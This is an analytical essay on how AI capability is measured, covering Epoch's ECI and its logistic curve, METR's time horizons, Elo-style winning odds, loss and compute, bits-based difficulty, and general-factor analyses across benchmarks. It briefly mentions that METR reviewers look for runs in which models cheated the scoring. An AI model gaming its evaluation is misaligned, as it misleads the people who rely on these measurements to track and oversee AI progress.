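Epoch's data are much less decisive. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped line 86.8%. They judged that the two performed about equally well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. This isn't surprising, because a straight line with the right steepness stays within 6 percentage points of the logistic curve, and the typical error of either fit is about 10 percentage points.

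Better data would narrow the choice of curve, but they could not settle the choice between adding and multiplying that Luce and Narens described. Let S = e^C and T = e^D. The formula then becomes

expected score = S^α ÷ (S^α + T^α).

This predicts the same score for each model on each benchmark, but if C rises by the same amount every year, S grows exponentially.

The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, apart from being shifted and stretched. Suppose the best models go from 20% to 80% on a new benchmark in a year. If its slope is like ARC-AGI's, they gained 13 index points, and if it is like WeirdML's, they gained 35. The fit separates these cases using the same models' scores on other benchmarks, which is reliable only if the curves share a shape. Designers tend to aim new benchmarks at current models. If they gradually started to write tests with a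 differently shaped curve, this could show up in the index as a change in the models.

### Equal slopes, unequal slopes or order alone

The strongest argument for equal distances on the scale applies when every question has the same slope. The formula then reduces to the Rasch model, which Wright defended as a form of conjoint measurement. If model B has twice model A's odds of answering one question correctly, it has twice A's odds on every question, regardless of difficulty. A step of a given size multiplies the odds by the same factor anywhere on the scale, and researchers can check whether the data fit this pattern.

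AI results often don't fit a model that gives every question the same slope. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports fits to eight safety benchmarks, treating each prompt as a question. Slopes varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight. Once slopes could vary, adding parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips rarely improved the fit. Some researchers still use equal slopes. For example, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a formula that predicts a language model's answers from ability minus difficulty alone.

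Epoch lets the slopes vary, which makes the ECI a two-parameter model, one that gives each question a difficulty and a slope. A one-point gain in capability therefore no longer has the same effect on every benchmark. The order of difficulty can even reverse. In Epoch's example, a model at 140 scores lower on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, and a model at 150 scores higher. Conjoint measurement requires tasks to keep the same order of difficulty for every model, so it can't justify the index's distances, which depend on the logistic curve.

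When AI models take the same questions, their ability estimates in the Rasch model depend only on how many they answer correctly. With unequal slopes, two models with the same accuracy can get different estimates because their errors fall on different questions, as Jo and Wilson (2026) note in *Position*. They regard item response theory as one of several theories of capability and want evaluators to state which one they are using.

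Epoch could try to build a Rasch index using only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. It would have to discard much of its data, and a good fit would prove little because Epoch would have chosen the benchmarks for their similar slopes. Even if this worked, equal steps on the index would represent equal proportional changes in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but not necessarily equal gains in useful work.

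Mokken scaling drops the assumed curve. Beyond the conditions it shares with the other methods, it requires only that more capable models do at least as well on every question. Far more data can meet this requirement. But without the curve, researchers can only rank models and can't measure the gaps between them.

Parametric models, including Rasch, can estimate the distances between abilities only because test-takers are inconsistent near their limits. Michell has raised this as a puzzle, since it is odd that sharper questions should destroy the interval scale. Suppose every question had a sharp threshold, so that every AI model below it failed and every AI model above it passed. An AI model that passed the ten easiest questions would be better than one that passed nine, but the results wouldn't show how much better.

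One reply is that a gradual rise in the success rate gives real information about ability, which sharp thresholds would discard. This argument works best if the inconsistency is random. Jo and Wilson argue that much of the inconsistency in AI models is systematic, because the models' errors depend on how a question is worded, what else is in the prompt and which settings the evaluator uses. Some of the fitted differences in capability may therefore come from how evaluators write and run their tests.

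### Epoch's defence of the index

Epoch AI claims that equal jumps in ECI points are equally impressive, but it adds in its FAQ that other things people care about need not be linear in those points. It also says that the number of points gained per year has no meaning by itself, although a change in that number means that progress has sped up or slowed down.

In the formula, linearity means that a given gain in points always multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark by the same factor. On ARC-AGI, ten points multiply the odds by about 8, whether the model starts at 100 or at 140. Going from 100 to 110 would raise its expected score from 0.007% to 0.06%, and going from 140 to 150 would raise it from 25% to 72%. Epoch can defend the claim about odds as long as the curve fits. It is much harder to justify calling the two gains equally impressive, and the fitting process doesn't test whether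 they are.

The practical case for the index is stronger. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number over-simplifies capability, but their formula explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The ranking of models also broadly matches users' experience. The method needs no new tests or human votes. It also doesn't use models' release dates or the computing power used to train them, so Epoch did not produce the straight line of recent progress by assuming a trend.

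The results are also fairly stable. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median estimate of the frontier's growth was 0.54 of their units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that fixes the zero and the unit made little difference. They also found that models came out only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies publicise than on benchmarks the companies don't mention, a difference that could easily be chance.

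These checks are good evidence that the index doesn't depend on a few odd benchmarks, but they can't show that the distances between its scores are right, because they all use the same logistic curve.

Critics of those distances accept that a different link function would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models and leave the overall pattern intact. They cite the correlation of about 0.97 between index scores and ranks. But ranks are a poor measure of the pace of progress, because the top rank rises by one every time a company releases a slightly better model. A company could make it rise faster by splitting one big release into ten small ones.

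### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

People's impressions offer a rough test of whether equal gains on the index are equally impressive, and the index did badly on the best-known example. In a version that included models from before 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. They said the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Their estimates make it 1.6 times as large, although many people had found it less impressive.

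Ho and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users experienced the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gradually. The other is that the early estimates are wrong, since only a handful of models in the data date from 2019 to 2023, and few of them were tested on the same benchmarks as later models. Epoch's current index starts in 2023, which removes GPT-3 from the comparison.

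Critics argue more simply that if the distances come from the assumed curve, there was no reason to expect them to match how impressed people were. On this view, leaving out GPT-3 makes the mismatch harder to notice but doesn't fix it. Few people have firm feelings about whether o1 lies halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so an odd result over that shorter range would draw little comment.

Researchers could test all three explanations. They could ask people who had never used the models in between to compare the outputs of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. If those people still found the first step bigger, the instalments would not be the cause. Running GPT-3 and its contemporaries on more benchmarks would show whether sparse data made the first step look too small. Refitting the same scores with other link functions would show how much of the 1.6 comes from the logistic curve. Measuring progress in METR's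 hours makes the mismatch much worse, because the time horizon grew about 30 times as much from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

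## Scales with their own units: time, winning odds, bits and compute

The size of a point on Epoch's index depends on a curve that Epoch chose. Other measures of AI use units that existed long before language models, such as the minute and the bit. Most of these units have a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning that it lacks on Epoch's index. For each measure, though, it remains an open question what is being doubled. METR's time horizon is the best developed of these measures, and the one people most often treat as a measure of AI capability itself.

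### How METR measures a time horizon

At METR, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) first timed experts on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 shorter tasks of their own, as described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the tasks take people from one second to 16 hours. METR (2026) later expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

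The people are contractors in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR asks them to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of staff who checked the task.

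METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model, six times each, inside a program that lets the model use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In terms of odds, the curve is

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β.

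Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the model should succeed half the time. For an imaginary model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 80% |
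| 4 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | ¼ | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is one hour. If the slope were 2, its 80% horizon would be two hours, but its 50% horizon would still be four hours.

A model's success rate can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even near its 50% horizon. METR puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passes about a third, always fails about a third and gets mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the estimate.

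The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach up to 27 hours, well past the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its older set.

The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

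Fitting one curve to every task can also make a model's time horizon fall when the model does better, which should not happen with a good measure of capability. If someone edits the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter. The extra successes make the curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon goes up.

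### The same picture in points and minutes

Taking logarithms of METR's formula gives

ln(odds) = β × (ln h − ln t).

Epoch's formula is ln(odds) = α × (C − D). It is the same as METR's if the model's capability, C, is the logarithm of its time horizon and the task's difficulty, D, is the logarithm of the time humans take. METR measures difficulty by timing humans, whereas Epoch infers it from the models' results. METR also fits a slope for each AI model, and Epoch fits one for each benchmark.

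If both organisations are picking up the same underlying ability, a straight line on Epoch's graph should therefore be an exponential curve on METR's. Ho and colleagues checked this with models that appear in both sets of data. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the others. The line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). With C on their original scale and the horizon in minutes, it is

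horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

For some well-known models, it gives:

| Model | Capability (C) | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

METR's own figures are about 110 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, so the conversion is nearly exact for o3 and about a third too high for GPT-5.

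The table also shows that the same progress can look steady or sharply accelerating, depending on the scale. Measured by C, o1 was about two-thirds of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but measured in minutes it was only about a quarter of the way.

On Epoch's current scale, each extra point multiplies the predicted horizon by about 1.17. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 3.8 months, and METR's latest figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months. Ho and colleagues fitted the line relating the two measures in 2025, so this match is a modest success for the line on later data. Progress looks gradual on Epoch's graph and explosive on METR's mostly because Epoch's score rises with the logarithm of the horizon.

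METR's raw scores show much the same progress as its time horizons, with about 6 more percentage points of tasks solved for each doubling of the horizon. This is partly because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly across doublings of the time humans need to complete them, so each doubling of the horizon brings roughly the same number of new tasks within a model's reach.

Single benchmarks predict the horizon less well than the index does. Ho and colleagues had enough data to test 18 benchmarks, and the median R² was 0.62. SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. That is surprising because METR's tasks are mostly software too.

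### Whether hours are amounts of capability

If capability were proportional to the time horizon, "twice as capable" would finally mean something. The trouble is what else would follow.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 719 minutes, up from 293 for Opus 4.5. If capability is linear in the horizon, this update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing combined.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is noisy, and on the 80% horizon the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the objection doesn't depend on this pair of models, because each doubling of a quantity adds as much as everything that came before. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would now match all its past progress every 3.6 months, and it would have done so about every seven months when models could barely write a line of code.

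Few people who have used the models would rank one version update above all the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. A defender could still accept this conclusion, since savings that double every year also grow more in the latest year than in all earlier years combined. Treating capability as a fixed multiple of the horizon, perhaps plus a constant, doesn't avoid the conclusion, because the relative sizes of the steps stay the same. Avoiding it requires a nonlinear scale, such as the logarithm of the horizon, which turns METR's curve into a straight line.

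There is a good explanation of why the bend might belong there. Human working time may rise exponentially with difficulty. Suppose that a bicycle mechanic changes a tyre in five minutes and rebuilds a wheel in an hour, and that a beginner needs half an hour and six hours. The beginner is six times slower at both. In symbols, ln(human time) = D − A, where D is the task's difficulty and A is the person's ability. If an AI model with capability C succeeds half the time on tasks of difficulty C, its horizon satisfies

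ln h = C − A.

Steady growth in C then makes the horizon double at regular intervals. On this account, the exponential growth comes from how people slow down on hard tasks, and AI may have been improving at a steady pace.

Research on people supports the first step. Psychologists usually find that the logarithms of the times people take to answer test questions roughly follow a bell curve, and they often model ability as a multiplier on time. METR's engineers were also about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from METR's own code. The gap partly reflects the engineers' familiarity with the code, but it shows that a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular kind of person.

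The formula also explains why doubling times are more reliable than horizons. Slower contractors would have a lower A, which would raise every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. This no longer holds if stronger people tend to do the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test with the published data. Hard tasks would then have shorter measured times than if the people who timed the easy tasks had done them, and METR would underestimate how fast the horizon is growing. The same bias could arise when METR adds longer tasks and hires new people to time them.

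None of this proves that the logarithm is the true scale. Perhaps people's sense of capability compresses something that is really growing exponentially, as eyes and ears compress brightness and loudness. The data fit both interpretations, as Luce and Narens would have predicted.

### The case for hours as a unit of value

The best reason to keep hours as a unit is that employers pay for labour by the hour. If a day's labour costs eight times as much as an hour's, a model that can do a day's work might seem eight times as valuable as one that can do an hour's.

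METR's time horizon measures the longest piece of work that a model can handle as a whole. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An employer can also fill a day with eight one-hour tasks, so the value of a longer horizon depends on how much paid work comes in long pieces. If the economy contained as many paid hours in tasks of one to two hours as in tasks of two to four hours, four to eight, and so on, each doubling of the horizon would bring the same amount of extra work within reach. Exponential growth in the horizon would then produce linear growth in the value of that work.

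METR has never said that its hours measure capability in general. METR says they measure how long tasks take people, not how long an AI model can run on its own, since models usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do. The hours are closer to what a new hire or freelancer would need than to what someone who knows the project would need, so an eight-hour horizon is not an experienced employee's working day. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

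The horizon also differs greatly between kinds of work. When METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, it found similar exponential trends but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon in hours should therefore be reported with the kind of task it applies to.

If every horizon were shorter in real work by the same factor, the doubling time would be unchanged. Naam gives some reason to doubt that the factor is constant. At 80% success, the horizon that OpenAI measured in its own staff's work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply, though this evidence covers only one company over four months. The horizon also seems only weakly related to productivity, since METR's studies of software developers found effects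 of roughly 20% in either direction while the horizon grew about fivefold.

Some work may have no usable time horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgment tasks in METR's November update. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But measuring a time horizon requires marking each attempt as a pass or a fail, and people may disagree about what counts as a pass in work like this.

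### Winning odds

Competitive games have a ratio scale based on winning odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, every player has a strength, and A's odds of beating B are A's strength divided by B's. A player of strength 6 has 3-to-1 odds against a player of strength 2, which means winning three times out of four. The scale has a true zero, since a player with no strength never wins, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent.

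Elo ratings, which chess organisations use, are logarithms of these strengths. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a 100-point lead anywhere on the scale gives a 64% chance of winning. Under the model, a player rated 2400 has odds of 1,000 to 1 in their favour against one rated 1200, so "twice as good" is not a useful description of the difference.

METR's formula has the same form. With a slope of 1, an AI model's horizon is its Bradley–Terry strength in a contest against tasks, and each task's strength is the time people need for it. Evaluators can also treat every question on a benchmark as an opponent. A model that gets half right has odds of 1, and a model that gets a third right has odds of ½, so the better model has twice the strength. Some leaderboards instead ask people which of two models gave the better answer and calculate ratings from the votes.

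For games, winning odds come close to measuring ability directly, because being good at a game largely means winning it. But the size of the unit depends on the match format. If A beats B in 60% of single games, A's strength is 1.5 times B's, a gap of about 70 Elo points. In best-of-five matches between the same two players, A wins 68%, which raises the ratio of strengths to about 2.15 and the Elo gap to 133 points, although neither player has improved. Luck has less influence over a longer match, so the same difference in skill gives the stronger player better odds.

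The best chess programs no longer lose to people, so their odds of winning a decisive game are effectively infinite, but hardly anyone would call them infinitely better. They win largely because people eventually make mistakes. Against each other, the top programs draw so often that tournament organisers start games from lopsided positions to make wins more likely. The ratings then partly measure how well a program handles positions it would never have got into.

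Winning odds can be badly misleading for work that has no opponent, which is most work. If one model's programs were always about 1% faster than another's, the model would win nearly every comparison. Its strength, measured by those odds, would be hundreds or thousands of times higher, even though a customer who only needs the program to run would barely notice the difference.

### Prediction loss and effective compute

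Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Loss measures how bad their predictions are. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit on that token, and a model that gives it a quarter has a loss of 2 bits. A loss of zero would require a model to be certain and right every time, which is impossible on ordinary text because writers are not fully predictable. As developers add data and computing power, loss falls in a more regular pattern than almost anything else in AI.

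Researchers also report loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the number of bits. Each reduction of one bit halves the perplexity, so going from 2 bits to 1 lowers it from 4 to 2. Here too, someone has to choose whether to measure progress by differences or by ratios.

The larger problem is that predicting text is no longer a good guide to what models can do. Hernández-Orallo (2026) writes in *Artificiality's First Exam* that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was a good proxy in the early days of language models but no longer suits the evaluation of general capability. Companies now train models further after they have learned to predict text, and let them reason at length before answering. Both can make a model far better at solving problems without making it better at predicting the next word. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with reaction times. They can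 measure them in milliseconds, but reaction times correlate only weakly with intelligence, so reacting twice as fast does not make someone twice as intelligent.

Effective compute converts a model's performance into the amount of computation that a fixed, older method would need to match it. If a new method reaches an old model's level with a tenth of the computation, it is ten times as efficient. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to estimate how quickly this efficiency improves. Computation has a true zero and meaningful ratios, so effective compute is a sound scale for how much computation a given level of performance requires. It doesn't measure the distance between levels, so a tenfold increase in effective compute leaves open how much better the model is.

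### Difficulty in bits

Hernández-Orallo has proposed a test that measures difficulty and ability in bits. He argues that this gives a ratio scale that doesn't depend on which models take the test. He calculates the difficulty of each question in advance, whereas Epoch can estimate a benchmark's difficulty only after models have tried it.

The questions are sequences, much like those in IQ tests. A model might see H, H, L, B, B, C, which are the first letters of the symbols for the chemical elements, and have to give the next five terms. The difficulty depends on how much help a small language model, the reference machine, needs in order to continue the sequence. It has two parts:

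difficulty = bits in the cheapest hint that works + log₂(tokens that the reference machine uses).

A hint takes more bits if its wording is less predictable to the reference machine, given the terms it has already seen. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. Roman numerals starting from i need no hint, so all 8 of their bits are for working time. For the American states in the order they joined the Union, the description that works with the fewest bits takes 36, and the total is 46.

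The formula adapts a measure of complexity from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Levin showed how to search for an unknown rule by trying possible programs and giving the simpler ones more time. Each extra bit of difficulty roughly doubles the length of the search, so the number of bits is the logarithm of the search effort.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 sequences, and 107 passed a check that the rule produced the same terms each time. The next filter removed any sequence whose visible terms also fitted a different rule of similar complexity. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, this left 71 sequences. Qwen3-14B could continue 51 of those with a hint, and these made up the main test. Because the models under test get no hints, a sequence that a weak reference machine can continue may be too hard for much stronger models. The hardest sequence came to 380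 bits, but the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, falls below a third at about 190 bits.

Twelve models tried each sequence three times, and an attempt counted as correct only if all five terms were right. Models failed more often on sequences with more bits, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and performance. Each model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted curve passes 50%. For the ten models that also have an ECI score, ability correlated with that score at +0.76.

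These are strong results for a test that needs so few resources, but they provide little evidence that bits are the right unit. The number of characters in the original rule also correlates with performance, at −0.68, though characters are not a plausible unit of intelligence. Bits did better on the harder sequences, where the correlation across six of the strongest models was −0.48 for bits and −0.31 for characters. Some of the ability estimates are also doubtful. Claude Fable 5.1 refused many of the questions, so another Anthropic model supplied roughly two-fifths of the answers recorded under its name.

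Two arguments support the claim that this is a ratio scale. The first is that bits have a true zero and add up, as lengths do. The second comes from comparing the abilities Hernández-Orallo got with three reference machines. If the machines all measure from the same true zero, their results should differ only by a constant factor, as lengths in feet and metres do. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under the larger Qwen3-14B, and forcing the lines relating the machines' results through zero hardly worsened the fit. This check was not one of the study's planned research questions, and the location of the zero is less certain without two very weak models whose abilities are near zero.

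The comparison is evidence for a shared zero, but even a perfect result couldn't show that equal numbers of bits are equal amounts of capability. Squaring every ability would keep the results from the two Qwen machines proportional, with a factor of 2.13 instead of 1.46, but would completely change the gaps between models.

The apparent gap between models also depends on whether one reports bits or the search effort behind them. GPT-5.6 Sol passes half the time at about 160 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at about 77, so Sol is roughly twice as able when measured in bits. In search effort, the 83-bit gap is a factor of about 10 million billion billion. Both figures describe the same twelve models and the same 51 sequences, which are all in English and mostly about Western culture. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, but one bit of difficulty in a game may not equal one bit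 in a sequence puzzle.

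## Whether one dimension is enough

Epoch's points, METR's hours and Hernández-Orallo's bits each place AI models on a single scale. Whether models belong on one scale is a separate question from whether distances along it mean anything. The order of the models could be right even if nobody knew how far apart they were, but there may also be no right order. If one cook makes better bread and another makes better fish, neither has to be the better cook overall, and it makes little sense to ask how much better one is.

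### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a single quantity, general intelligence, or g. Later psychologists found the same pattern across many populations and sets of tests. A general factor is one number per test-taker that summarises what the tests have in common. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

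AI models also show this pattern. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A model's coding score therefore predicts its score on a mathematics test nearly as well as a second mathematics test would. This makes it harder to say that a model is good at mathematics in particular. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that mathematics tests are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability if they correlate with each other no more strongly than with history quizzes.

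Researchers often measure the strength of a general factor with principal component analysis. This method replaces many test scores with a few weighted sums of them, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Each later component is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

With two positively correlated benchmarks, the first component is in effect a model's average score and the second is the difference between its two scores. If the benchmarks correlate at 0.8, the average accounts for 90% of the variation and the difference for 10%. When K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share is

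share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K.

Krakauer analyzed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks that cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance, and the second explained 7%. The first would explain 20% if the benchmarks were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so it was close to a plain average.

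### Age and size

Much of that 90% comes from comparing old models with new ones. Models from 2023 were worse than models from 2025 at nearly everything, so their scores on almost any two tests will correlate. Krakauer therefore fitted a trend over time to each benchmark and kept only how far each model was above or below it. Models that were above the trend on one benchmark still tended to be above it on the others. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71, which gives the first component a share of 77%.

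Model size also affects how strongly task scores correlate. *Quantifying construct validity* analyses 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for each model's number of parameters, the values that a developer sets by training. The thesis concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. The factor may still be real, since larger models may well be more capable in general, but part of it reflects how much developers spent on each model rather than how different abilities depend on each other.

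Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance in scores fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This evidence is thin because four models can differ from each other in only three independent ways, so the first component would explain more than a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Models released close together also differ less in general ability, so the general factor's share should fall even if nothing else has changed.

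Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation is that most benchmarks correlate negatively with each other once the general factor is removed, at −0.24 on average. But with five benchmarks of equal weight, subtracting the shared component gives an average of about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that still correlate positively may be informative. Hard mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems correlated with programming.

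### Claudiness

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for what a single number misses. He used the data behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Burnham gives no percentage for the second component, but he found it borderline significant when he compared it with components from random data of the same shape. The rest were no larger than noise would produce.

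The second component had a recognisable pattern, however. It gave positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of video and visual physics and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham called this component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

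A borderline result could be chance. Burnham also filled gaps in the table with scores from the five most similar models, which can make a pattern look clearer than it is. Two other checks found a similar pattern, though they use much of the same data. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with the predictions of their one-number formula. On SWE-Bench Verified, the formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. These are exceptions, since the formula explains 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results.

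The pattern has lasted, at least in part. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the models' general ECI scores with their scores on single-subject versions of the index. Recent Claude models still score higher on software engineering than on the general index. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. The math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores, a gap of less than a month of progress at the current rate.

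Specialisation therefore hardly affects comparisons between generations. GPT-4 is 36 points behind Claude Fable 5, and no plausible mix of benchmarks would reverse their order. Specialisation matters a great deal when a buyer is choosing between close rivals such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose order reverses on software engineering.

### One ability, or many that rise together

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark data. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. He thinks Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional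 at advanced mathematics.

Psychologists have debated a similar question for over a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that test scores can correlate without a single general ability, if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. Developers train most AI models on much the same text from the internet, which is an obvious source of overlap.

The difference matters for tasks that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a company that wants a model to inspect unusual machinery could rely on a high general score, but in the contingent world, the model might be no good at the job until a developer had trained it on something similar. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the results follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

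Some researchers think evaluators don't need to settle the question. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks, which doesn't require an underlying trait called intelligence. This is a sensible way to describe a model's breadth, but the result depends on which tasks are included, and the average alone gives no reason to expect success on other tasks.

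### People and models on one line

A single capability scale fails badly when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, which are hard for many models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, skilled people without specialist training score 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scores about 95%. If each test-taker gets only one number, the scale can't rank people above many models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

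The researchers outside Epoch who rebuilt its index with human test-takers in 2026 ran into this problem. For their one-axis version, they had to drop eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then gave every test-taker four abilities, and gave every benchmark four weights for how much each ability counts. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. They named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

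| Axis | Typical tests | How the best AI models compare with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as freelance projects | Roughly level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unclear, because the newest models have not taken them |

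The researchers compared the versions by checking how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. On a logarithmic measure of accuracy, the four-axis version scored about 1,000 higher than the one-axis version, with a standard error of 33. The improvement is decisive, but the data included people and the tests that people find easy, and one axis cannot account for those results. The comparison therefore doesn't show that four axes are needed to describe AI models alone.

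The four axes are also less certain than this result suggests. The average test-taker has only about six scores, and many different sets of axes fit those scores equally well. Repeated runs settled on the same axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people much lower on the agentic axis, so the comparison with a skilled generalist is uncertain.

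### What a profile predicts

Larger datasets can test for specialisation among AI models alone. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed how more than 4,000 open models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, including a single factor and six unrelated abilities, and chose one with a general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark.

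Hardy and colleagues tested each structure by how well it told right answers from wrong ones in data left out of the fit. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The single factor scored 0.90 and the chosen structure scored 0.95. A structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, but it couldn't account for the correlations between benchmarks. They call a strict single-factor view untenable, although one factor gave most of the improvement over guessing.

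The smaller factors help predict how training will change a model. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor, but size made almost no difference to the instruction-following factor. Training on instructions was associated with a large increase in that factor and, less reliably, a decrease in the factor specific to reasoning about stories. The gain and the loss would partly cancel out in a total score.

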